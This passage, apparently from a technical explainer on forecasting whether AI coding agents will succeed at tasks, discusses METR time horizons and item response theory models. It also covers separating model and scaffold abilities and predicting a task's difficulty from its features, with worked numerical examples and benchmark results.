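Kwa and colleagues found that average success across models correlated strongly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a person, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8. But their tasks ran from one second to 30 hours. The tasks in an engineer's backlog might take from 20 minutes to a day, and human time may predict little within that narrower range even if the correlation is strong over the wider one.

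Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts almost nothing about difficulty for tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. Using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of rising steadily with the logarithm of human time. The fitted curve was nearly flat in that range and close to a straight line elsewhere. Their models predicted success on held-out groups of tasks better than a METR-style curve did on all 12 measures they tried, though some of the differences were small. For the invented agent, METR's formula raises the chance of failure from about 1% on a three-minute task to 7% on a 30-minute one. If the flat stretch is real, the two chances of failure should be much closer.

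The relationship also changes with the kind of work. METR reports that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, the price of a job had no correlation with whether a model could do it, although price ought to reflect an engineer's hours. Even within software, Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks than on other tasks of the same length. Messy features include limited resources and an environment that changes during the work. The engineer should probably lower her forecast if her bug has several such features, but she can't calculate by how much from METR's formula.

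Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the relationship on a more uniform set of tasks. Project Euler is a website that publishes mathematical problems for people to solve by programming, along with the fastest solution times. For each of 50 recent problems, they used the geometric mean of the five fastest times as the human time. Their data included 3,840 attempts at these problems by AI systems in 26 configurations.

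Success on the Project Euler problems fell smoothly as human solving time rose. With the problems sorted into six groups by solving time, Ord's constant-hazard curve fitted the groups' success rates with a median $R^2$ of 0.92 across 22 configurations. For GPT-5.4, the curve gave a half-life of 4.1 hours, close to the 4.3-hour horizon from METR's formula. The 80% horizons of the three best models were roughly a third of their 50% horizons, as Ord's formula predicts, whereas on METR's tasks the 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. Perhaps Project Euler problems that take a person equally long vary less in difficulty than METR's tasks do, which would make the average curve steeper.

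But grouping the problems hides the differences between them, which matter to someone with only one problem. The study's comparison of human and machine effort gives some idea of these differences. Among problems that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time, the number of tokens it generated per correct answer rose with human time to the power 0.64, so it used about 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that took people ten times as long. Human time accounted for 54% of the variation in the logarithm of tokens per correct answer. Ranking the problems by human effort and by the model's effort gave only moderately similar orders.

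The fast solvers on Project Euler are much quicker than ordinary professionals, so an hour of their time isn't equivalent to an hour on METR's scale. The scaffold matters here too. GPT-5 had a horizon of 0.56 hours when prompted directly and 1.44 hours inside an agent scaffold, though the two setups also differed in other ways.

### Current horizons and the tasks behind them

METR has added tasks since the original paper. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's plot of horizons ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

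Zhao's analysis of the newer data release gives horizons and slopes for several recent models. The last two columns of the table follow from METR's formula.

| Model | 50% horizon | Slope $\beta$ | 80% horizon | Chance on a 2-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.0 hours | 0.79 | 42 minutes | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 0.80 | 52 minutes | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1 hours | 0.61 | 68 minutes | 74% |
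| GPT-5.2 | 17.2 hours | 0.67 | 129 minutes | 81% |

Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is more than twice Claude Opus 4.5's, but its chance of completing a two-hour task is only seven percentage points higher, because its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Someone who compares agents by their 50% horizons alone would expect a much larger improvement on everyday work.

The exact values are not very reliable. Zhao's procedure, which differs from METR's, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 2.2 hours on the older release. METR's estimate in January 2026 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With a slope of 0.8, that interval implies a success rate anywhere from 48% to 87% on a two-hour task. Horizons can also depend on how evaluators score runs in which an agent cheats, which a later section covers.

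The intervals are wide because there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post about the earlier suite, counted only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. The newer suite has more tasks, but few of the longest ones, which are needed to test the best models, have measured human times. Experts estimated the times for 29% of the 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. In his exchange with Moss, Barry said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

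When an agent passes most of the available tasks, it is hard to estimate its 50% horizon, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. Holmes and Schmitt had this problem with Project Euler, where only three or four of the 50 problems were longer than the best models' horizons. They estimated a 50% horizon of 3.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 9.3 hours. Their estimates of the 80% horizon were better supported because many more problems were close to that length. The 80% horizon is probably also more useful to someone deciding what to delegate, since it describes the task lengths at which an agent usually succeeds.

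### Guessing the human time

METR timed people on its tasks before applying the formula, but the engineer has to guess how long her bug would take a person. If her guess is off by a factor of two, the forecast odds of success are off by a factor of $2^{\beta}$, which is 1.74 when the slope is 0.8. If the bug would take two hours, the correct forecast for the invented agent is 81%. If she guesses one hour, she gets 88%, and if she guesses four, she gets 71%. The error in the forecast probability is largest near the horizon. For a task that really takes 12 hours, guesses of 6 and 24 hours give 64% and 36% instead of 50%.

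Larger errors are common even among specialists. Barry recalled hearing that, for tasks where METR had both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement. An engineer who is unsure how long a task takes can make a forecast for each plausible length and average them. If one, two and four hours seem equally likely, the average chance of success is 80%, so uncertainty in both directions barely changes the forecast, but consistently guessing too low is more harmful.

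The engineer is likely to guess too low if she imagines doing the work herself, because she knows her own code and METR's times come from people who were new to the project. On a small set of METR's internal software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched the predictions based on the contractors' times and were worse than those based on the maintainers' times. A fix that would take the engineer 20 minutes might therefore count as anything from 100 minutes to six hours on METR's scale. The invented agent's chance of success would then be between 83% and 64%, not the 95% she would get by entering 20 minutes. She would get a better estimate by asking how long the bug would take a competent programmer who had never seen the repository.

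If other agents have already tried the task, she may not have to guess. BRIDGE, a method described in the next section, converts difficulty estimated from agents' results into human time.

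## Forecasting from the results of other agents

The engineer can look at how other agents did on a bug instead of guessing how long it would take a person. She may have these results if her team ran an older agent on part of the backlog. Researchers mostly use results from public benchmarks. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) uses published task-by-task results from ten benchmarks, each with 45 to 607 tasks and 12 to 101 agents.

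These results form a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. Each filled cell records a success or a failure, but many cells are empty because few agents have tried every task. Item response theory (IRT), the family of models that grew out of Rasch's and Lord's work on educational tests, gives a probability of success for every empty cell.

### One ability, one difficulty

The simplest of these is the Rasch model, in which the probability of success depends only on the gap between the agent's ability $\theta_a$ and the task's difficulty $\beta_t$:

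$$p_{at} = \sigma(\theta_a - \beta_t),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in METR's formula.

An agent with an ability of 1.0 has an 82% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty −0.5, 50% at difficulty 1.0, and 18% at difficulty 2.5. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on any task by $e$, or about 2.7.

To fit the model, a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded results most probable. With $y_{at} = 1$ for a success and 0 for a failure, it maximises

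$$L = \prod_{\text{filled cells}} p_{at}^{\,y_{at}}\,(1-p_{at})^{1-y_{at}}.$$

Empty cells don't enter the product, so an agent loses nothing by skipping a task.

Simple averages are misleading when some agents haven't tried every task. Suppose only strong agents with an ability of 2 tried one task, only weak agents with an ability of −1 tried another, and half of each group succeeded. Both tasks have a success rate of 50%, but their difficulties are about 2 and −1. Our agent, with an ability of 1.0, has a 27% chance of succeeding at the first and an 88% chance at the second.

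Even one result from a weaker agent is useful. Suppose the engineer thinks her bug is equally likely to have a difficulty of −0.5, 1.0 or 2.5, which makes her forecast 50%. If an older agent with an ability of 0 has tried the bug and failed, the higher difficulties become more likely and her forecast falls to 41%. If the older agent succeeded, her forecast rises to 68%.

Tasks that every agent failed have no finite difficulty estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty goes to infinity. Researchers usually add a prior, an initial assumption about which values are plausible, but the prior then largely determines how hard such a task appears. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) stresses that accurate difficulties require models of widely varying ability. If every agent in the table is too weak for a task, the table can't show whether a stronger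 agent would find it easy.

### Fixing the scale

The forecasts depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change them. Researchers therefore have to fix the zero point by convention, such as by setting the average ability to zero. A difficulty of 1.0 in one fit may not match a difficulty of 1.0 in another.

The same problem can occur within a single table. If one group of agents tried only one benchmark and another group tried only a second one, the results don't show which benchmark is harder. Comparing the two requires some agents that tried both benchmarks, or some tasks that both groups tried.

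Even a well-linked scale has no natural unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed models and whole benchmarks on a common scale, but the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* describes a score such as 2.54 as hard to interpret. One remedy, described below, is to anchor the scale to the time humans take to complete tasks.

The two-parameter model adds a discrimination $\alpha_t$ for each task, which sets how sharply success depends on ability:

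$$p_{at} = \sigma\big(\alpha_t(\theta_a - \beta_t)\big).$$

Two tasks can both have a difficulty of 1.0 but differ in discrimination, with one at 0.5 and the other at 2. An agent with an ability of 2.0 has a 62% chance of succeeding on the low-discrimination task and an 88% chance on the other. An agent with an ability of 0 has chances of 38% and 12%, so it is more likely to succeed on the low-discrimination task. The Rasch model can't represent this reversal because it ranks the tasks in the same order for every agent.

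*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses a four-parameter model, which adds a floor for tasks that an agent can pass by chance and a ceiling for tasks that even a perfect agent might fail, perhaps because the tests are faulty. Estimating each extra parameter requires more results per task.

### Splitting an agent into model and scaffold

A new agent is often a familiar model in a familiar scaffold, even if nobody has tried the two together. Ge and colleagues use this by giving the model and the scaffold separate abilities and adding them:

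$$p = \sigma(\theta_{\text{model}} + \theta_{\text{scaffold}} - \beta_t).$$

Suppose the model contributes 0.7 of the ability of 1.0 in the example, and the scaffold contributes 0.3. If the engineer moves the same model to a scaffold that contributes 0.8, the agent's ability becomes 1.5.

| Task difficulty | Scaffold at 0.3 | Scaffold at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 82% | 88% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 62% |
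| 2.5 | 18% | 27% |

The better scaffold multiplies the odds of success by about 1.65 on every task, but adds the most percentage points where the agent's chance was near 50%.

The split also helps to link benchmarks. Leaderboards rarely share whole agents, but they often share models or scaffolds, so Ge and colleagues could fit four coding benchmarks together. Excluding tasks that no agent solved, the average difficulty on the joint scale was −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster.

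The split was tested on held-out agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together. The other benchmark in this test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, consists of tasks in a computer terminal.

| AUROC on unseen pairings | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Split-ability model | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Oracle fitted to all the results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

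The model comes close to the oracle, but the test is fairly easy because the difficulty of the tasks was already known from other agents' attempts. The baseline in the top row also used those results and lacked only an estimate of the new agent's ability.

When every agent has tried every task, the Rasch model ranks tasks in the same order as their average success rates. For an engineer with one agent, the two methods would therefore rank the backlog almost identically, and most of the improvement from 0.852 to 0.930 must come from comparing different agents. The model does give her a better probability. A recent agent may be almost certain to solve a task that half of all past agents solved, but the average success rate would still give her 50%.

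The method cannot predict the success of an agent whose model or scaffold is wholly new, because it has no ability estimate for that component to include in the sum. Ge and colleagues excluded such agents from the test, along with agents that combine several models or don't disclose which model they use.

Many scaffold abilities are also poorly estimated. In the joint fit, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once. If a scaffold has run with only one model, the results show the sum of the two abilities but not how much comes from the scaffold. Claude Code's estimated ability was surprisingly low, at −0.71, but the data support this estimate, since Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

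### Testing a new agent on a few tasks

If the engineer can run her agent on some benchmark tasks, she can measure its ability directly. Running all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $350 to $500, according to Ge and colleagues, so they adapted a method from computerised exams that picks each question in light of the answers so far. For a new pairing of known parts, it works like this:

1. Add the model's and scaffold's abilities to get an initial estimate, and use past errors of such estimates to set how much to trust it.
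2. Choose the task with the most Fisher information, a measure of how much its result should narrow the estimate. In the Rasch model this is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the agent has a 50% chance.
3. Run the agent on the task, update the ability and choose again.

For an agent with an ability of 1.0, the task of difficulty 1.0 has an information value of 0.25, and the other two tasks in the example have values of 0.15 each. If an agent nearly always solves a task, another success on it adds little information about the agent's ability.

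Ge and colleagues tried this on 30 held-out agents. The initial estimate, before any runs, was off by 0.79 on average, enough to turn a true chance of 50% into a forecast of 69% or 31%. That is far from precise, but testing on randomly chosen tasks, with only a vague initial guess, took about 10 tasks to do as well. By about 40 tasks the methods had converged, because the results outweighed the starting point. Running 40 tasks would cost roughly $28 to $40 at the average cost per task.

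The number of tasks limits how precisely an agent's ability can be estimated, however well the tasks are chosen. Under the Rasch model, each result adds at most 0.25 of Fisher information about ability, so without a prior the standard error after $n$ tasks is at least $2/\sqrt{n}$. This minimum is 0.63 after 10 tasks and 0.32 after 40. An error of 0.32 in ability moves a 50% forecast by about eight percentage points.

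With the two-parameter model, the information becomes $\alpha_t^2\,p(1-p)$, the rule in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), so tasks with high discrimination get priority. However, *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* warns that selecting tasks by information alone tends to favor ones that are too hard and too similar, and instead takes the most informative tasks from each band of difficulty. This seems sensible for the engineer too, since her backlog contains both easy and hard bugs.

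She could test a completely new agent in the same way, starting from a vague guess about its ability. But to forecast whether the agent will fix her bug, she also needs an estimate of the bug's difficulty. If no agent has tried the bug, she would have to predict its difficulty from the task itself, as the next section explains.

### From difficulty to human time

METR's formula from the last section is the Rasch model with an added slope, using the logarithm of human time $t$ as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon $h$ as the ability. With a slope of 1, it simplifies to $p = h/(h+t)$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is best known for predicting who will win a game from the players' ratings. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests that the slope may be needed because measured task durations are noisy.

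In *BRIDGE*, an ICML paper, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) instead estimated difficulty from agents' results alone, then checked whether it tracked human time. Their table of agents' results combined METR's 170 tasks with SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (security puzzles), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (tasks from 44 occupations), and 51% of its cells were filled. They fitted the two-parameter model to the whole table, then used METR's tasks to fit a straight line between the estimated difficulty and the logarithm of human time.

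The line fitted well, with an $R^2$ of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a 10-minute one would take a person nearly two hours.

They then used the line to predict human times for other benchmarks. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the fastest recorded human time, although the $R^2$ was only 0.45. These figures exclude tasks that no model solved, because their difficulty estimates were unreliable. On SWE-bench Verified, where the human times are rough bands such as "15 minutes to 1 hour", the predictions increased with each band and matched the labels better than estimates from two language models given the task descriptions.

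A simpler method, which measured each task's difficulty by its average success rate, systematically underestimated human times on both benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the method not accounting for differences in the models' abilities, the same problem as in the example with two groups of agents.

They tested the effect of missing data by deleting 70% of the filled cells at random, and the difficulties estimated from the remaining cells still had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals. But the real gaps aren't random. Of the 14 models with results on METR's tasks, only six also had results on SWE-bench Verified, and only one had results on Cybench. The conversion to human time for the other benchmarks depends heavily on those few models, and random deletion doesn't test what would happen without them.

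Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 highest of the models in their data and put its 50% horizon at roughly two hours. METR's estimate for that model was more than twice as long, though its wide interval includes two hours.

An engineer whose agent and task are both in the table can forecast directly from ability and difficulty, without converting difficulty into human time. The conversion helps when other agents have tried her task but all she knows about her own agent is its METR horizon. She can then convert the task's difficulty into a human time and use METR's formula.

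The fitted probabilities from this table for METR's tasks don't give the chance that one run will succeed, because Liu and colleagues counted a model as successful on a task if at least half of its runs passed. This rule makes agents look more consistent than they are. For example, an agent with a 70% chance of passing each of eight runs will pass at least half of them 94% of the time.

### Eleven agents on 250 security repairs

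A more recent fit uses the result of each attempt separately. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) tested eleven agents on 250 software repositories containing security flaws that the researchers had inserted. The agents had to find and repair the flaws without being told what or where they were. Each agent tried each task four times, and a repair passed only if it blocked the attack and kept the software working.

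The researchers fitted a Rasch model in which the number of passes out of four follows a binomial distribution, assuming that an agent's attempts at a task are independent and equally likely to pass. The agents fell into three tiers.

| Tier | Agents | Chance on the median task |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra | 77% |
| Middle | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Grok 4.7 | 61% |
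| Lower | GLM 5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max, Mistral Large 4, Hy4 Preview | 42% |

These percentages are enough to make other forecasts. Going from 42% to 77% multiplies the odds of success by 4.6, and under the Rasch model the same multiplier applies to every task. If a lower-tier agent has a 20% chance of completing a repair, a top-tier agent should have about a 54% chance.

Top-tier agents passed 66% of their attempts overall, well short of the 77% for the median task, because the set includes many very hard tasks. The model estimates that even the strongest agent would fail 66 of the 250 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) more often than not.

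### Does one number describe an agent?

The Rasch model assumes that a stronger agent has a better chance on every task, which few researchers believe literally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* states that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, but uses one for simplicity. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes multidimensional versions of IRT, in which each agent has several abilities and each task has several demands.

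On the security repairs, the best agent changed with the type of flaw. Claude Opus 5.5 led outright in three of the ten classes and GPT-6 Astra in another three. Some changes of leader would happen by chance, because the top four agents were within three percentage points of each other overall and each class had only 17 to 40 tasks. This weakens the evidence that the agents have separate skills.

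The agents' consistency gives another clue. If two agents have almost the same ability, the Rasch model gives them almost the same chance on each task, so they should pass some attempts and fail others on about the same number of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had such mixed results on 66 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 44. If the expected number were 55 for both, chance would produce a difference with a standard deviation of at most 10.5, so a gap of 22 is unusual though not conclusive. GPT-6 Astra may be more likely to pass or fail all four attempts at a task. Refusals might also contribute, because the researchers counted an attempt as a failure if the model's provider declined the request, and a safety filter could block all four attempts at an easy repair.

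### Do models and scaffolds simply add up?

Ge and colleagues found that splitting ability into two parts lowered the AUROC on held-out results by at most 0.005. This supports the split, but is little evidence that adding is the right way to combine the parts. On SWE-bench Verified, adding the two abilities scored 0.939, while using only the larger or only the smaller scored 0.937. The engineer would draw quite different conclusions about changing scaffolds from each of these rules, yet their scores are almost the same. One reason may be that even on Terminal-Bench 2.0 there were only about three scaffolds per model.

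Adding the abilities also implies that a better scaffold helps on every task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. The additive model would then forecast no change on any task, even though some tasks have become easier and others harder.

Ge and colleagues caution that splitting an agent's ability into model and scaffold parts could stop working as companies train models for particular scaffolds. In the security benchmark, three of the top four models each ran in a scaffold that no other model used, so those results don't show how much of the performance came from the model and how much from the scaffold. The engineer has reason to trust a forecast for a new pairing less if the model was built to work in a different scaffold.

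### Do agents fail independently?

The fitting formula multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that once ability and difficulty are known, one result gives no further information about another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption can be more problematic for some AI benchmarks. Bugs from the same repository can violate it, since an agent that can't get the project's tests to run may fail to fix all of them for that reason. Twenty such failures are then closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty, and the fitted ability will look more certain than it is.

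Forecasts for a batch of tasks also depend on whether the results are independent. If an engineer hands over ten bugs, each with an 80% chance of being fixed, she should expect eight fixes on average whether or not they are. With independent results, the chance that all ten are fixed is 11%. If a shared cause makes them succeed or fail together, that chance could be as high as 80%, with a 20% chance that none are fixed.

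### When a weaker agent wins

Sometimes a weaker agent solves a task that a stronger one fails. This doesn't contradict the Rasch model, which even predicts how often it should happen. For one attempt each by a strong agent $s$ and a weak agent $w$ on the same task,

$$\frac{P(\text{only } w \text{ succeeds})}{P(\text{only } s \text{ succeeds})} = \frac{p_w(1-p_s)}{p_s(1-p_w)} = e^{-(\theta_s-\theta_w)}.$$

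Task difficulty doesn't affect the expected ratio of tasks that only the weaker agent solves to tasks that only the stronger agent solves. For every 100 tasks that only the stronger agent solves, there should be about 37 that only the weaker one solves if their abilities are one unit apart, and about five if they are three units apart. A much higher number would suggest that the agents are good at different kinds of tasks or that something else, such as a faulty scaffold, is interfering.

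On 17 of the security repair tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed at least once and Claude Opus 5.5 failed all four attempts. The reverse happened on 33 tasks. Luck could account for some of the 17, because an agent with a 30% chance of passing each attempt fails all four 24% of the time.

When a weaker agent succeeds at a task that a stronger agent fails, the fitted model's estimates of ability and difficulty shift slightly. But as long as the stronger agent's estimated ability remains higher, the model still forecasts a higher chance of success for it on every task, including the one it just failed. The two-parameter model has the same limitation.

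The engineer can choose an agent more reliably by using results on the task itself. Repeated runs of a task tend to have the same outcome, as they did in METR's data, so an agent that has already succeeded is probably the better choice for redoing the task or fixing a similar bug, even if it ranks lower overall.

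## Estimating the difficulty of a task no agent has tried

The Rasch model requires a difficulty estimate for the engineer's bug, which so far has come from the results of agents that had already tried it. Most bugs in a backlog are new, but a new bug usually resembles some old ones. A program can therefore identify which features are associated with difficulty in tasks whose difficulty is known, then check the new task for those features.

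### Two stages

Ge and colleagues adapted this method from work by Truong and colleagues on question-answering tests. It has two stages:

1. Fit the Rasch model to agents' results on past tasks, which gives each of those tasks a difficulty $\beta_t$.
2. Describe each past task by a list of numbers $f_t$, its features, and find the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that best predict difficulty from them:

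$$\hat\beta_t = w \cdot f_t + b.$$

The second stage uses ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors in $\hat\beta_t$ plus a penalty on large weights. Some kinds of features have thousands of numbers per task, while a benchmark may have only a few hundred tasks, so without the penalty the regression could fit the past tasks perfectly by coincidence and do badly on new ones.

Here is how it would work for two bugs, using three real rating scales from Ge and colleagues' study and invented weights. Suppose the regression gives

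$$\hat\beta = 0.8 \times \text{debugging complexity} + 0.5 \times \text{codebase scope} - 0.4 \times \text{error specificity} - 1.2.$$

| | Bug with an exact error message | Intermittent crash |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging complexity (1–5) | 2 | 4 |
| Codebase scope (1–5) | 1 | 3 |
| Error specificity (1–5) | 5 | 2 |
| Predicted difficulty | −1.1 | 2.7 |
| Chance for an agent with ability 1.0 | 89% | 15% |

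The engineer can estimate the difficulty of both bugs without having an agent try either one. She also needs her agent's ability on the same scale, which she can get by the methods in the last section.

### What the regression has to work with

The simplest feature is the length of the task description. A long description may mean that the task is big or that the writer included helpful detail, so it isn't obvious whether length should predict higher or lower difficulty.

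Ratings are more informative. Ge and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task using a rubric with scales like the three above. Error specificity, for example, runs from 1 for vague symptoms to 5 for an exact error message or stack trace. Another scale measures how much of the solution the description gives away. A second model, GPT-5.4, explored each repository and rated features such as how many files the fix would probably change. The team collected 28 ratings per task and used 15 in most experiments.

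An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Ge and colleagues gave an open model the task, its reference solution and a question about how difficult the task would be for a coding agent. Instead of having the model answer, they used its internal state at the last token as the embedding. Across the 17 models they tried on SWE-bench Verified, AUROCs ranged from 0.791 to 0.824, so the choice of model made only a modest difference.

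Krsteski and Meyer added a less obvious feature, the entropy of a reasoning trace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first writes out its reasoning about the task, up to 4,000 tokens. A small open model then reads the trace and, at each position, assigns a probability $p(v)$ to every token $v$ that might come next. The entropy at that position is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

If the small model is sure of the next token, $H$ is close to zero. If it splits its probability evenly among four tokens, $H$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. A trace full of surprising steps may mean that the task needs unusual reasoning. Krsteski and Meyer found that predictions on familiar benchmarks improved when they used the spread of the entropy and how it changed over the trace, as well as its average.

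### New tasks from a familiar benchmark

Ge and colleagues tested their predictors by hiding some of a benchmark's tasks, fitting the regression to the rest and forecasting results on the hidden ones. The baseline predicted the agent's average success rate for every task. The oracle was a Rasch model fitted to all the results, including those on the hidden tasks.

| AUROC on new tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
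|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embeddings | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Both combined | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Oracle | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The combined features cover a little over half the distance from the baseline to the oracle on SWE-bench Verified, and between 30% and 41% on the other three benchmarks. Fifteen ratings do about as well as the much longer embeddings, and adding the embeddings to them barely helps.

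The choice of rating model can matter more than the choice between ratings and embeddings. On GSO, a benchmark of making programs faster, a combined predictor scored 0.804 when Claude Opus 4.6 rated the features, but only 0.701, below the baseline, when GPT-5.4 rated the same features. On SWE-bench Verified, the two raters gave almost the same result.

### Without the solution and the tests

These figures are too optimistic for the engineer, because she has neither the reference solution nor the tests. Even the ratings meant to describe only the problem statement draw on both. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 rated how hard a bug would be to debug, the prompt also contained the fix.

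Ge and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with some of the material removed. They collected the affected ratings again so that the removed material could not influence them. The table starts with the problem statement and adds one source at a time.

| AUROC using ratings | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
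| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

The third row matches the engineer's situation, since she has the bug report and the code. On SWE-bench Verified, her improvement over the baseline is 0.079, compared with 0.127 for a benchmark designer who has all the information. On GSO she gets no improvement. The useful information about difficulty there is in the solution, perhaps because a slow function looks much the same whether the fix is a cache or a redesigned algorithm.

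The problem statement does nearly as well as the full set only on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the rating model was also given each task's label of easy, medium or hard. Some of the 0.789 may therefore reflect someone else's judgement of difficulty, which wouldn't be available for a new bug.

Embeddings' scores drop more than ratings' when the solution is missing. On SWE-bench Verified, embeddings score 0.824 with the solution and 0.755 with the problem statement alone, which is only 0.037 above the baseline.

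Tests help predict difficulty partly because they often check things that the issue doesn't mention, so an agent can fix everything the issue describes and still fail. The description alone doesn't reveal this difficulty, but an engineer who writes acceptance tests before delegating the task could include them in the features used for prediction.

### Tasks from an unfamiliar benchmark

So far the regression has learned from tasks in the same benchmark as the new task, but the engineer's repository isn't in any benchmark. In a test closer to her situation, Ge and colleagues fitted everything to three benchmarks and forecast results on the fourth.

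| AUROC on an unseen benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embeddings | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Ratings | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Both combined | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Oracle | 0.913 | 0.912 |

The predictors still beat the baseline, but they close less than half of the gap between it and the oracle. Adding embeddings to the ratings now makes the forecasts worse. The estimates for GSO are also imprecise. The ratings beat the baseline by 0.105, with a 95% interval from 0.040 to 0.166.

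These predictors again had the reference solutions and tests. Ge and colleagues did not test prediction on an unfamiliar benchmark from the task description alone, which is the engineer's situation.

Krsteski and Meyer work in a situation closer to hers. Their features use descriptions of the task, its environment and the actions available to the agent, but no reference solution. Their 17 benchmarks include tasks in web navigation, mathematics and office work as well as coding. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty, with difficulties rescaled within each benchmark.

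| Rank correlation | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy, one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

Entropy is the most predictive single kind of feature, though it is weak by itself. The full set adds entropy from four more models, disagreement among the five models, information about the benchmark, and the structure of the description. Squaring the correlations suggests that the full set explains roughly 16% of the variation in the difficulty ranking on familiar benchmarks and 5% on unseen ones.

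A version of the full predictor put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order 68% of the time if the benchmark was familiar and 60% if it wasn't. On unfamiliar benchmarks, its rank correlation averaged 0.277 but varied widely (standard deviation 0.259), so the predicted order was probably useless on some of them.

More elaborate methods didn't close the gap between familiar and unseen benchmarks. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, raised the rank correlation on familiar benchmarks to 0.475 but reached only 0.130 on unseen ones, compared with 0.295 for ordinary linear regression. Measuring entropy with more models also improved predictions on familiar benchmarks, but not reliably on unseen ones. Krsteski and Meyer suspect that the extra models all respond to the same quirks of a benchmark's phrasing and formatting.

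Embeddings did well for Ge and colleagues, so their poor results here are a little surprising. But Krsteski and Meyer used a much smaller embedding model and applied it to the reasoning trace, while Ge and colleagues' best embeddings included the solution. When Ge and colleagues embedded only the problem statement, their results weren't far above the baseline either.

### Is it cheaper than just running the agent?

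Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing their features takes 25 times fewer tokens than measuring difficulty directly. They assume that direct measurement on a benchmark of 100 tasks takes ten runs per task and 100,000 tokens per run, or 100 million in total. Computing the features takes about 4 million.

This is a big saving for someone designing a benchmark. The calculation is different for the engineer, who has one bug and one agent. Computing the features uses about 40,000 tokens per task, and a single trial run uses 100,000. Some of the feature tokens go through small, cheap models, so the difference in price may be larger than the difference in tokens. Even so, she learns far more from a trial run than from a predicted difficulty, and the run might fix the bug. Predicting difficulty makes more sense when runs are long or risky, when the backlog is large, or when the time she spends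 checking the agent's work costs more than the run.

### Rating tasks on named abilities

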